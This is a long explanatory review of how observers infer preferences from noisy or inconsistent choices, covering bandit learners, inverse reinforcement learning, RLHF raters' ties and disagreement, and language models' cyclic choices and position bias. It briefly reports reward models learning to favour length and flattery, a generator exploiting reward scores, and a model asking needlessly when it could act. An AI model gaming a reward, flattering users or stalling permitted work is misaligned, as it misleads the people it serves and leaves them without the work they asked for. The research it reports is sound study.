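Trying the route that looks worse may add a few minutes to the commuter's trip today, but the route could turn out to be better, and that discovery is worth more the more trips she has left. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, analysed the choices of 65 students between two simulated slot machines, one of which paid more on average. The experimenters dictated the first four plays of each game, and so controlled what the students knew. The students then had either one or six free choices. Wang and Wilson repeated each set of opening plays several minutes later without telling the students.

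When students had six choices left instead of one, they contradicted themselves more often on their first free choice and were more likely to pick the machine they had seen less of. Someone who knew that the machines were equally good would have no reason to react to the number of choices left. An observer who ignored that number would conclude that the students saw a smaller difference between the machines in the longer games, although the payoffs were the same.

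If the commuter were about to change jobs, the assistant could check whether she stops trying route B in her last few weeks. If she does, she was probably exploring, because the leaving date shouldn't matter to someone who finds the routes equally good.

It is less clear whether people explore by choosing at random. Wang and Wilson estimate that at least 14 percent of the variability came from repeatable responses to the on-screen payoffs that their model didn't capture. The rest could be random, or come from things they didn't measure, such as where a student was looking. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used neural networks to look for hidden patterns in about 1.27 million trials from 1,392 people. The networks fitted the choices better than the traditional model, but choices in long games were still harder to predict than those in short ones. So the traditional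 model's simplicity can't fully explain why people seem more random when they have more choices left.

### Which option is best, and by how much

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can prove about the preferences of someone who is still learning. In their simplest setting, the learner takes one action a in each of T rounds and sees its reward R(a), a fixed number between 0 and 1. The observer sees only the actions and guesses the reward function in every round.

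The learner's regret is what she would have earned by always taking the best action, minus what she did earn:

regret = T × R(best) − [R(a₁) + … + R(a_T)].

She is a no-regret learner if her regret stays below some f(T) that grows more slowly than T, so that her average regret per round approaches zero. If f(T) = √T, for example, her regret is at most 20 over 400 rounds and at most 100 over 10,000. In the on-time example, where payoffs depend on luck, Thompson sampling is no-regret on average and the other two rules are not.

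The best-response error is the reward lost in each round by acting on the observer's guesses. The size error is the largest difference in each round between the guessed and true reward of any action. Both errors are added up over all rounds.

The observer can keep the best-response error small by copying the learner. Its first guess is arbitrary. In each later round, it assigns a reward of 1 to the learner's previous action and 0 to every other action. Acting on this guess repeats her previous action, so the observer loses exactly what she lost in the round before. It loses at most 1 on the first guess, so the total is at most 1 + f(T). In tasks with several situations, the observer copies her last action in each one, and the number of situations replaces the 1.

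No strategy for the observer can guarantee a small size error. Suppose the learner takes route A in every round. She has no regret whether A is worth 1 and B is worth 0 or both are worth ½. Her actions are the same in both cases, so the observer must make the same guesses. But the true value of A differs by ½ between the cases, so the guesses must be off by at least ¼ per round, averaged over the two cases. In at least one case, the total error over T rounds is therefore at least T/4, however large T is.

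One of these cases is exact indifference and the other is the strongest preference possible. An observer of a no-regret learner can therefore identify an option that is best or tied for best, but generally can't tell how much better it is than the others. An assistant that copies the commuter can pick a route for her, but it can't tell whether route A is worth paying a toll for.

If the observer knows f, it can learn more when she keeps varying her choices. With two routes, regret is the difference in value between them times the number of trips on the worse one. Suppose her regret over 400 mornings is at most 20, and she took B on 120 of them and A on the other 280. Then A can be better by at most 20/120 ≈ 0.17, and B by at most 20/280 ≈ 0.07. If she had taken A every morning, A could be better by any amount or not at all. So when a good learner keeps varying her choices, that is evidence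 that she is nearly indifferent, but a learner who always makes the same choice may also be nearly indifferent.

### A learner who never stops trying everything

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also study a Boltzmann learner, who applies the softmax rule with a fixed β to her current estimates of the rewards. Her estimates approach the true rewards, in the sense that her largest error about any action, summed over T rounds, stays below some f(T) that grows more slowly than T. Her choices keep varying even after she has learned the rewards, so feedback doesn't remove this kind of inconsistency either.

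Because she keeps trying every action, the observer can use an averaging strategy. It counts how often she has taken each action so far and finds the rewards for which softmax would give exactly those shares. For two routes, with the rewards set to add up to zero, this gives

R(A) = ln[p(A)/p(B)] / (2β) and R(B) = −R(A),

where p is the share of trips on each route. A seven-to-three split with β = 1 gives 0.42 and −0.42, a difference of 0.85 as before. Her early mistakes count for less as the trips add up. If her own total error grows like √T, the observer's total size error grows only slightly faster than that, and its average error per round goes to zero.

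The guarantee is weak over realistic periods. With a seven-to-three split, β = 1, f(T) = √T and 95 percent confidence, it allows an error of about 1.7 after 400 mornings, which is four times the size of the estimated rewards. To use the strategy, the observer must also know β, which choice frequencies alone can't determine.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that an observer can do better on a third measure, the difference between the softmax choices that the guessed and the true rewards imply. They expect some algorithm to keep the total difference below a multiple of β√(|A|T), where |A| is the number of actions. They conjecture a similar bound for tasks with several situations, but have proved neither. Either bound would also limit the best-response error in its setting. The averaging result already limits that error, since acting on rewards that are off by at most e loses at most 2e.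 Unlike the conjectured limits, though, this one gets worse if the decision-maker rarely tries some action.

### What the order of exploration adds

The learner in the impossibility proof never explores. When a learner does explore, the moment she gives up on an option can show how much worse it is. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, show this for two standard families of bandit algorithms. In one, successive arm elimination, she takes all the remaining options in turn and drops any whose average payoff falls too far behind the best. In the usual version, with T rounds in total and n tries of each option so far, "too far" means by at least

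2 × √(2 ln T / n).

An observer who sees her drop an option after n tries can use n to estimate the gap. With T = 10,000, an option she drops after 460 tries is worse by about 0.4, and one she drops after 1,840 tries is worse by about 0.2. As with response times, a slow decision suggests that the options are nearly equal. Even with only two options, she would typically never drop one that is worse by less than about 0.12, so the observer couldn't tell it from an equal one.

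Guo and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee the observer an expected error below 1/16 × 1/√n, where n is now the expected number of times the learner tries the option. A learner who finds the best option quickly therefore reveals less about the others. In their simulations, the observer's estimates were better when the learner explored more and lost more reward.

The observer has to know how the learner explores. A learner might try options at random for the first T^(2/3) of T rounds (100 out of 1,000) and then stick with the one that did best. She is a no-regret learner, but she explores for the same length of time whether the options are nearly equal or far apart, so the observer can't infer the size of the gap from her choices. If the observer knows her algorithm but not how cautious she is, it can still learn relative gaps, such as that one option is twice as far behind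 the best as another.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, infer what the learner currently believes about the gap, which may be wrong. Thompson sampling with two routes illustrates the idea. Suppose her beliefs about the two average travel times are independent normal distributions, each with standard deviation σ. Then

P(A) = Φ(gap / (σ√2)),

where the gap is the time she expects to save on A and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. σ depends on how unsure she was at first, how much travel times vary and how many trips she has made. An observer who knows the first two can calculate it without seeing a single travel time.

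Suppose she takes A on seven mornings in ten. She expects A to save her 7.4 minutes if σ is still ten minutes, but only 0.74 minutes if σ has shrunk to one minute. So the same split suggests she has a lot to learn in the first case and is nearly indifferent in the second.

The calculation becomes unreliable once the commuter settles on a route. With σ at five minutes, a rise in A's share from 70 to 70.9 percent adds 11 seconds to the implied gap, but a rise from 99 to 99.9 percent adds more than five minutes. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the learner still has a sizeable chance of choosing either option. They use an approximation of Thompson sampling that works for any number of options. In one of their simulations, the learner updated her beliefs only once every 500 to 2,000 choices, far less often than a commuter would, so that the observer could estimate her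 choice probabilities between updates.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) aims to recover an agent's reward function from its sequence of decisions. It assumes that the agent learns slowly and that the observer knows how fast it learns.

### Helping someone who is still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps a person who is still learning what she likes. In each round she suggests an option, the robot takes that option or a different one, and she sees the payoff. The robot sees her suggestions but not the payoffs.

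If a person already knows what she likes and only slips now and then, a robot can choose whatever she has suggested most often. This can fail if she is still learning what she likes. Suppose she knows what route A is worth but not route B, and always suggests the one that looks better so far. After a bad morning on B, she suggests A. Once A is also her most frequent suggestion, neither she nor the robot ever tries B again, even if it is better. Her suggestions are now consistent, so the robot will treat them as a firm preference.

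A robot that takes her learning into account can avoid this by trying every option from time to time and otherwise taking her most frequent suggestion. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair will then almost always take the best option in the long run, as long as she suggests the option with the best record more often than any other.

Inconsistent choices can make someone easier to help. Suppose a person suggests options to a robot using win-stay-lose-shift: she suggests the last option again if it gave a reward and a different one if it didn't. If rewards are all-or-nothing, the robot can infer every reward from her suggestions and use this information as well as any learner could. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, her regret with the robot's help was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided learner.

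The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total payoff over 50 rounds.

| Simulated learner | Robot knows how she learns | Robot assumes she knows what she likes |
|---|---|---|
| Best record so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |

These learners are simple programs, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to people. The benefit also depends on modeling the learner correctly, since a robot trained to help one kind of learner sometimes harmed another.

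In another version, the robot has to either choose for her or let her choose. Chan and colleagues trained a robot that began by trying all the options evenly so that she could learn about them. It then watched what she chose and finally stuck with her apparent favourite. The assistant could similarly send the commuter along each route equally often for a few weeks and then let her choose. If she still used both, ignorance of their usual travel times would be a less likely explanation. But she could still be unsure each morning which route a freight train was blocking.

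## Raters' comparisons and the choices of language models

Developers of language models face the assistant's problem with thousands of people at once. They show paid raters two answers to the same question and ask which is better. A rater often sees a given pair only once, so most of the inconsistency developers find is between raters.

### How comparisons train a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the raters' picks to build a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The formula that links scores to picks usually comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 work on paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores, then

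P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

This is the softmax rule for two options with β = 1. Training, as *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) sets out, looks for the scores that minimise the average of

−ln P(preferred answer beats the other one).

If 70 percent of raters pick A and no other comparison constrains the scores, the loss is lowest when r(A) − r(B) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85, the same difference as in the commuter example. If raters split evenly, both answers get the same score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that real labels also reflect ambiguity, fatigue, expertise and disagreement about values. The formula turns all of these into a single difference in score.

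### Three readings of an even split

Raters may split evenly between two answers for different reasons. They may find the answers equally good and pick one only because the form requires a choice. Then either answer will do. They may be unsure which is better, for example because the answers give different doses of a medicine and they don't know which dose is right. Then somebody should look it up. Or half of them may firmly prefer short answers and the other half long ones. Then each user should get the length they prefer.

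Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that even unlimited labels can't separate such cases if raters have to choose and nobody records who gave which label. If the labels split seven to three in favour of A, anywhere from none to 60 percent of them could be coin flips by raters who would otherwise not have chosen. At 60 percent, the coin flips add 30 points to each side, and the remaining 40 percent of labels all favour A.

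Asking the same rater twice and letting raters abstain both improve the procedure. The table shows what each change would reveal in three extreme cases, all with an even split.

| Why the labels split evenly | Two raters disagree | One rater contradicts herself | Raters abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone guesses afresh each time | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Firm and opposed preferences | 50% | 0% | 0% |
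| Nobody has a preference, but the form forces a choice | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If each choice of A scores +1, each choice of B scores −1, and τ is the variance of the raters' average scores, then the rate at which two raters disagree is exactly τ/2 higher than the rate at which one rater contradicts herself. For example, if two raters disagree half the time and a single rater contradicts herself a fifth of the time, τ is 0.6, and stable differences between raters account for most of the disagreement.

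Stable disagreement may not be about values, though. A rater who wrongly believes that the higher dose is correct will pick it every time, and so will look like someone with a firm preference. Repeating a comparison also works only if raters don't remember and copy their earlier answers. Abstentions are ambiguous too, because an unsure rater may abstain as readily as an indifferent one. Saravanan and colleagues put ties, abstentions, refusals and incomparable answers into one category.

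Collecting the extra data can also be expensive. Their guarantee of sorting a single question into the right category, with a margin of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, requires about 960 labels with an abstain option, 15,000 repeated pairs and 61,000 ordinary labels. Such guarantees are conservative. In their simulations, which used a slightly larger margin, 512 ordinary labels and at most 64 of each other kind were enough, but the simulated raters followed the model exactly.

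### Adding ties to the formula

The Bradley–Terry formula has no place for a rater who answers "about the same". Rao and Kupper's extension of 1967 adds a threshold θ. If d = r(A) − r(B), then

P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + exp(θ − d)],

P(B beats A) = 1 / [1 + exp(θ + d)],

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With θ = 0 there are no ties and the formula is Bradley–Terry again. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set θ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, so that two equally good answers tie half the time.

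| Difference in score | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.85 | 43.75% | 43.75% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 87% | 11% | 2% |

If raters behave this way, the size of the inferred preference depends on how the observer handles ties. In the middle row, an observer who drops the ties sees 3.5 wins for A for every win for B and infers a difference of ln 3.5 ≈ 1.25 instead of 0.85. Another common method, counting a tie as half a win for each side, gives 0.65, which is too low. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that Chiang and colleagues used this method when ranking chatbots. Under a rival model by Davidson (1970), dropping the ties would not distort the estimate, because the odds of a win against a loss stay at seven to three.

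A tie label means the rater noticed no difference large enough to report. Rao and Kupper introduced the threshold for judges whose "sense of perception is not sharp enough" to detect small differences, so even in their account, judges may report a tie when the answers differ. A rater who can't tell which of two doses is right may also report a tie, even though one could be dangerous.

*EditReward* (2025), a study of reward models for image editing, finds that a tie in overall quality often hides opposite strengths, such as when each image is better on a different dimension. Its method turns such a tie into two training examples with opposite labels. A plain Bradley–Terry model treats these examples the same as a disagreement between two raters.

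### What happens when developers train on ties

Developers often discard ties. Chen and colleagues tested what developers lose by doing so in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. For translation, they had a model translate each sentence 32 times and scored the results with an automatic measure of quality. The two translations whose scores differed most formed a clear pair, and the two whose scores were closest formed a tied pair.

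Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better version marked as the winner, made the translations worse, but adding them as ties with the Rao–Kupper or Davidson formula did not. In both cases the ties kept the trained model closer to the one it started from. This makes sense because, if neither answer is better, the ideal model should keep the starting model's odds between the two. But the experiment used an automatic score to identify ties, so it doesn't show what raters mean when they report one.

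Other results are mixed. *RENEW* (2026) compares dropping ties with labelling them as even splits in three kinds of puzzle where a computer can identify exact ties, and finds only a small and inconsistent difference. *SoliReward* (2025), on generated video, keeps ties between two good outputs to stop the reward model from giving them very different scores, which a video generator could learn to exploit.

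Ties seem most useful for teaching a model what doesn't matter. Raters tend to favour long or flattering answers, so a model can learn to value length and flattery for their own sake. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) take a preferred answer, change only such surface features and present the two versions as a tie. If m is the difference between the model's current scores for the two versions, the tie's effect on the model is proportional to tanh(m/2). This is 0.76 when m is 2, 0.10 when m is 0.2 and zero when the model already scores the versions equally. Moya and colleagues chose ties with this in mind, and reduced the reliance on surface features about as much as with a larger random selection.

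These pairs are equally good by construction. The theory doesn't cover a tie label from a rater who couldn't judge the dose, because the two answers that rater compared differ in substance.

### Disagreement from hidden context

Raters may also disagree because of hidden context, meaning anything that affects their choices but is missing from the data, such as their expertise or how they read the instructions. Saravanan et al. cite theoretical work by Siththaranjan et al. and Shirali et al. showing that hidden context can systematically change what a reward model represents. Suppose 60 percent of users slightly prefer short answers and 40 percent badly need long ones. Each choice counts equally, so the short answer scores higher by ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41, even if long answers would do more good on average.

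Some raters may have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite Converse (1964), who found that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave nearly random answers. They also examined two datasets of human judgements about language models, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

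So inconsistency doesn't simply average out in these data, but the remaining raters aren't necessarily right. Some close votes would flip no matter which raters one removed, and a thoughtful rater may waver on a hard case because she sees both sides. Raters can also pass a repeat test while interpreting the question differently. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

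*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that human ratings often form clusters or opposite camps instead of scattering around an average. Shared uncertainty would be more likely to produce scatter, so clusters suggest opposed preferences or different readings of the question. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains automatic raters to predict the whole distribution of human judgements, which preserves the disagreement for later study but doesn't explain it.

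### Language models that contradict themselves

Language models also make choices, and researchers can study them more freely than they can study people. They can ask a model the same question hundreds of times in separate conversations, so that the model has no access to its earlier answers. Its choices are often inconsistent too.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 7 and 35 billion parameters. The models included versions of Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo and GPT-OSS. In each of four tasks, every model compared all possible pairs of 50 items. The tasks were to choose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the US city with more people, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and in four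 wordings.

The models' choices often formed cycles. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues tested for such patterns using strong stochastic transitivity. Under this rule, if A is chosen over B 60 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent of the time, A should be chosen over C at least 70 percent of the time. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were larger than a single noisy ranking would produce. They remained when the wording and order were fixed.

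Several consistent rankings can produce a cycle when combined. Suppose a model ranks A over B over C a third of the time, B over C over A another third, and C over A over B the rest. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores. Under ranking k, the chance of picking i over j is

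α/2 + (1 − α) × exp(rᵢ) / [exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)],

where α is the share of choices that the model makes by coin flip. For one pair, a coin flip and an exact tie look the same. Across many pairs they differ, because a model that flips a coin a fifth of the time will pick even a vastly better option only 90 percent of the time.

The mixture generally predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking, and often better, especially for the car dilemmas and half-lives. The effective number of rankings in the car dilemmas ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The higher figures are unreliable because five was the maximum and the method recovered five-part mixtures less well in simulations. In 8 of the 28 combinations, the fitted mixture had only one ranking even though the earlier test had rejected a single ranking for those as well, so mixtures can't be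 the whole explanation.

A single stable ranking can also break the rule, though not produce a full cycle, if some pairs are harder to compare than others.

A model whose choices fit a mixture of rankings doesn't necessarily have several systems of value. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the 50 cities by size, it placed Denver, the nineteenth largest US city, third in rankings that made up 41 percent of the mixture and forty-first in the ranking with the largest share. These comparisons have right answers, so the mixture reflects uncertainty or conflicting false beliefs. Chawla and colleagues call it "structured confusion", whereas they interpret the mixtures in the car dilemmas as several systems of value. That is plausible, but the interpretation is based on what the questions are about, since the statistical pattern is the same in both cases.

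### Token probabilities and position bias

For open-weight models, an observer can read the choice probabilities directly. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax rule. The user sets β through the "temperature", which is 1/β. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) treats the logits for the answers "A" and "B" as utilities on an unknown scale.

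Twelve models chose between pairs of investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, and answered with a single letter without reasoning first. Seven were open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. For the other five, which included GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, the probabilities were mostly estimated from repeated answers.

In 170 of the menus, both portfolios were the same. An unbiased model should give each letter a probability of one half. Buchanan and Foster measure how close it comes with

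1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / [P(A) + P(B)],

which is 1 for an even split and 0 for certainty. The averages ranged from 0.000 to 0.836, and nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, which corresponds to a split more extreme than 95 to 5. Almost all the open-weight models favoured the first option. An observer who took a near-certain answer as a strong preference would be completely wrong here, because there was nothing to prefer. The position works like the commuter's habit, deciding between options that are equally good.

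Buchanan and Foster remove this position bias by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the log-odds. Suppose appearing first adds 3 to an option's log-odds, appearing second subtracts 3, and the option's real advantage is 1. The model picks the option 98 percent of the time when it comes first (1 + 3 = 4) and 12 percent of the time when it comes second (1 − 3 = −2). The average of the log-odds is 1, which corresponds to 73 percent. Averaging the two percentages gives 55, so an observer who pools raw answers from both orders would mistake a clear preference for a near-tie.

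Buchanan and Foster think position bias matters only for identical or nearly identical portfolios. If it were equally strong for unequal ones, it would outweigh a surprisingly large advantage in expected return. For Qwen 3 (14B), the size of the bias and the estimated scale of the logits imply that this advantage would be about 12 percentage points.

After the correction, the models' choices looked much more consistent. All twelve models favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and their choices seldom formed cycles. A portfolio has only two numbers, both given in the prompt, which may explain why these models were more consistent than those in the car dilemmas. But adding a clearly worse third portfolio still changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. For Gemma 4 (31B), the average score on this test corresponds to those odds changing by a factor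 of about 15.

### What a near-even probability shows

The scale of the logits varies greatly between models. A return advantage of roughly one percentage point raises the log-odds of choosing a portfolio by 1.48 in Gemma 4 (31B) but only by 0.04 in Llama 3.1 (8B). With equal risk and no position bias, Gemma would pick the better portfolio about 81 percent of the time and Llama 51 percent. Yet Llama also gave the better portfolio the higher probability in every test where one was better on both return and risk. Its near-even split therefore reflects a weak response to differences in value more than a judgement that the portfolios are equal.

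A near-even probability can also come from uncertainty about a fact, from rankings that cancel out, or from a position bias that offsets a real advantage. An observer needs a reference point to interpret it, as with a person's response time or reported confidence. When a model reasons before it answers, the last token may be nearly certain in every run even though the answer differs between runs, so an observer would have to repeat the whole run to estimate how often the model chooses each option.

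### Letting models answer "equal" or "depends"

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 language models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then through 3,000 dilemmas in which each action favoured certain values. The models had to choose in one version, but could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" in the other.

When models could avoid choosing between abstract values, they did so in 48.2 to 100 percent of cases. Gemma-3-4B answered "Equal Preference" about 70 percent of the time, whereas Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "Depends". Forcing a choice would have made all of these answers look like preferences.

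Mahajan and colleagues then compared each model's ranking of abstract values with the ranking implied by its choices in the dilemmas, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers about abstract values but still had to choose in the dilemmas. This suggests many of the forced answers had been noise. When models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

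That fall doesn't show that the models had no stable values. The rankings ignore neutral answers. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so if a model is neutral on 90 percent of them, only 12 comparisons remain, too few to connect all sixteen values in one ranking.

"Equal Preference" suggests indifference. A model may answer "Depends" because it is uncertain in a way that more detail could resolve, because it can't rank the values at all, or because its training rewarded it for avoiding controversial positions. The available answers can also affect what a model chooses. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang's *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about other people's rankings, including some questions with no determinate answer. Adding an option saying that there was not enough information helped Gemini-2.5-Pro recognise these cases, but led Claude-4.5-Sonnet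 to choose that option even when the rankings settled the question.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in models that had to decide whether to act for users or ask them something first. Of GPT-6 Astra's 321 errors on 4,320 tasks, 303 were on tasks where it already had enough information to act. On a related set of paired tasks, spelling out the required form of the answer raised the share of pairs the model got entirely right from 77 to 98 percent. So the number of neutral answers depends partly on the form and isn't a direct measure of indifference.

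### Which tests carry over from people

Swapping the order of the options works even better on language models than on people, because a model in a new conversation has no record of the first order. If the model picks whichever option comes first, its answers reveal only position bias, but the log-odds from both orders can show whether it also has a weaker preference for one of the options.

An observer can also easily reword the question. If the choice changes between equivalent wordings, the observer shouldn't treat either answer as a settled preference. A choice that stays the same could still rest on a false belief, as when a model consistently overestimates a city's population.

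For language models, the small-improvement test needs to use logits rather than sampled answers. An observer who raised one portfolio's return by a point and sampled a hundred answers from Llama 3.1 (8B) would probably notice no change, and might conclude that the model couldn't compare the options. The logits would show a small shift toward the improved portfolio. Buchanan and Foster came close to running this test by changing one portfolio in steps until it overtook another. The preference reversed in all twelve models, so at some point each model was indifferent or close to it.

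Adding information is the most direct way to separate uncertainty from indifference, but none of the main experiments in these three studies does it. An observer could give DeepSeek-R1 14B the census figures and ask again about Denver. If the conflicting rankings came from uncertainty about population, they should then agree. For the car dilemmas, the observer could add facts about the people involved, but a new fact may both reduce the model's uncertainty and change which option is better by its standards. As with the commuter and her traffic report, choices that stayed evenly split would not prove indifference.

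## What happens when the observer assumes the wrong explanation

Each morning the assistant can send the commuter a traffic report, which takes a minute of her attention. If she has a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time and the routes differ by twenty minutes, the report saves her six minutes a trip on average, but it saves her nothing if she is indifferent.

| Net gain per trip (minutes) | She is uncertain | She is indifferent |
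|---|---|---|
| Assistant sends the report | +5 | −1 |
| Assistant stays silent | 0 | 0 |

She loses five minutes a trip if the assistant mistakes her uncertainty for indifference, and one minute if it makes the opposite mistake. Over 200 working days, these losses add up to nearly 17 hours and to three hours and twenty minutes, respectively. If p is the probability that she is uncertain, the report saves her 6p − 1 minutes a trip on average, so the assistant should send it unless it thinks indifference is at least five times as likely as uncertainty.

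A trial lowers the threshold further. If ten mornings are enough to show whether she uses the reports, and the assistant stops sending them if she doesn't, it risks ten minutes for a possible gain of 1,000. The trial is worthwhile once p is above about 1 percent. These figures depend on the twenty-minute gap. With a gap of two minutes, the report would save her only 0.6 minutes a trip and would never be worth sending.

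### Which modelling errors are harmless

An observer who uses inverse reinforcement learning makes a similar bet by choosing a model of how people turn preferences into behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in that model are harmless. Let R* be the commuter's true reward function and g the process that turns it into her policy. The observer believes that the process is f, and with unlimited data settles on some reward function R that satisfies

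f(R) = g(R*).

The model f is robust to the error if every such R is equivalent to R*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires R and R* to have the same best policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The table shows what an observer who assumes softmax can rely on.

| What the observer gets wrong | Correct best policy? | Correct ranking of all policies? |
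|---|---|---|
| The value of β | Always | Always |
| The form of the noise, but she takes the best action most often in every situation | Always | Not always |
| The form of the noise, and she sometimes favours a worse action | Not always | Not always |
| The discount factor, or where her actions lead | Not always | Not always |

Assuming the wrong β is harmless by both standards because softmax choices depend only on β times the difference in value. An observer who assumes half the true β infers differences twice as large as the true ones, but doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies.

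For the assistant, however, a wrong β can be the most harmful error. It has to weigh the value of a report against the one minute it takes, so it needs the size of the difference as well as the direction. Depending on β, the seven-to-three split fits a difference of either 0.85 minutes, which is too small for a report to be worth sending, or twenty minutes.

The second row covers a commuter whose β varies. At one junction she is alert (β = 1) and the better turn saves her one minute. At another she is tired (β = 0.1) and the better turn saves her four. An observer who assumes β = 1 throughout infers savings of 1 and 0.4 minutes. It recommends the better turn at both junctions but gives priority to the first, even though the second saves her more time. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) lets β differ between situations but reports only preliminary results.

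The third row includes the commuter with skewed errors, who usually took the worse route.

Assuming that people always choose optimally is riskier than assuming softmax, since Skalse and Abate prove that the optimal-choice model isn't robust to any error. An observer who uses that model has to treat the seven-to-three split as an exact tie, the reading Davidson and Marschak warned about.

### How large the harmful errors can be

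Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward function. In the 2022 paper, they had presumed that one would lead to the other. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. If the discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, the distance can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5. The same is true of errors about where actions lead, which matter whenever a person has false beliefs, as in Evans and colleagues' example of the closed noodle shop.

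Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.95. One reward function that fits gives the commuter an extra 950 points for reaching a bridge and takes away 1,000 when she leaves it one period later. Discounted at 0.95, the later loss is worth 950, so the two cancel. If her true discount factor is 0.96, the loss is worth 960, and an assistant that plans with the true factor will assign a ten-point penalty to crossing the bridge. This penalty grows in proportion to the bonus and the later loss, so even a tiny error in the discount factor can produce a penalty that outweighs everything she cares about.

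This is a worst case. An observer could exclude reward functions with huge bonuses that cancel out, but Skalse and Abate caution that it must be sure the true one isn't among them.

They also prove that a tiny error in the observed policy can put the inferred reward function almost as far from the truth as possible. This holds for softmax and for any other model in which behaviour changes continuously with rewards. It can happen when two options are nearly tied. With β = 1, taking route A on 50.1 percent of mornings implies that A is better by 0.004 minutes, and taking it on 49.9 percent implies that B is better by the same amount. The two rankings are opposite, so the distance between them is 1, yet choosing the wrong route would delay her by only about a quarter of a second. The distance measure doesn't reflect the size of the difference between the routes, so a large distance is alarming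 only if the split is nearly even for some reason other than near-indifference, such as ignorance of a large difference.

### Learning the mistakes from data

One response is to have a program learn people's biases, which Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. An observer who assumes the student's mistakes are random can't tell that the student underestimated the work. One who assumes the wrong bias, such as too much weight on short-term rewards, may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

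They used a neural network to represent how a person plans. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and that either her goals in some of the tasks are known or she is close to optimal. They needed these assumptions because Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that simplicity can't separate values from irrationality. When her goals in some tasks are known, the program first adjusts the network until it reproduces her choices in those tasks. It then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the rewards in the other tasks until they explain her choices there.

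In tests on simulated people, learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But the network planned imperfectly, and the harm from its errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, observers would need to compromise between learning everything from data and building in known biases. They expected better networks to improve their method.

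Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a person's biases can also help an observer who knows them to infer her preferences. A perfectly rational commuter takes route A every day whether it is better by one minute or by twenty, so an observer can't tell from her choices how much better it is. A softmax commuter with β = 1 takes it on 73 percent of mornings if it is better by one minute and on practically all of them if it is better by twenty.

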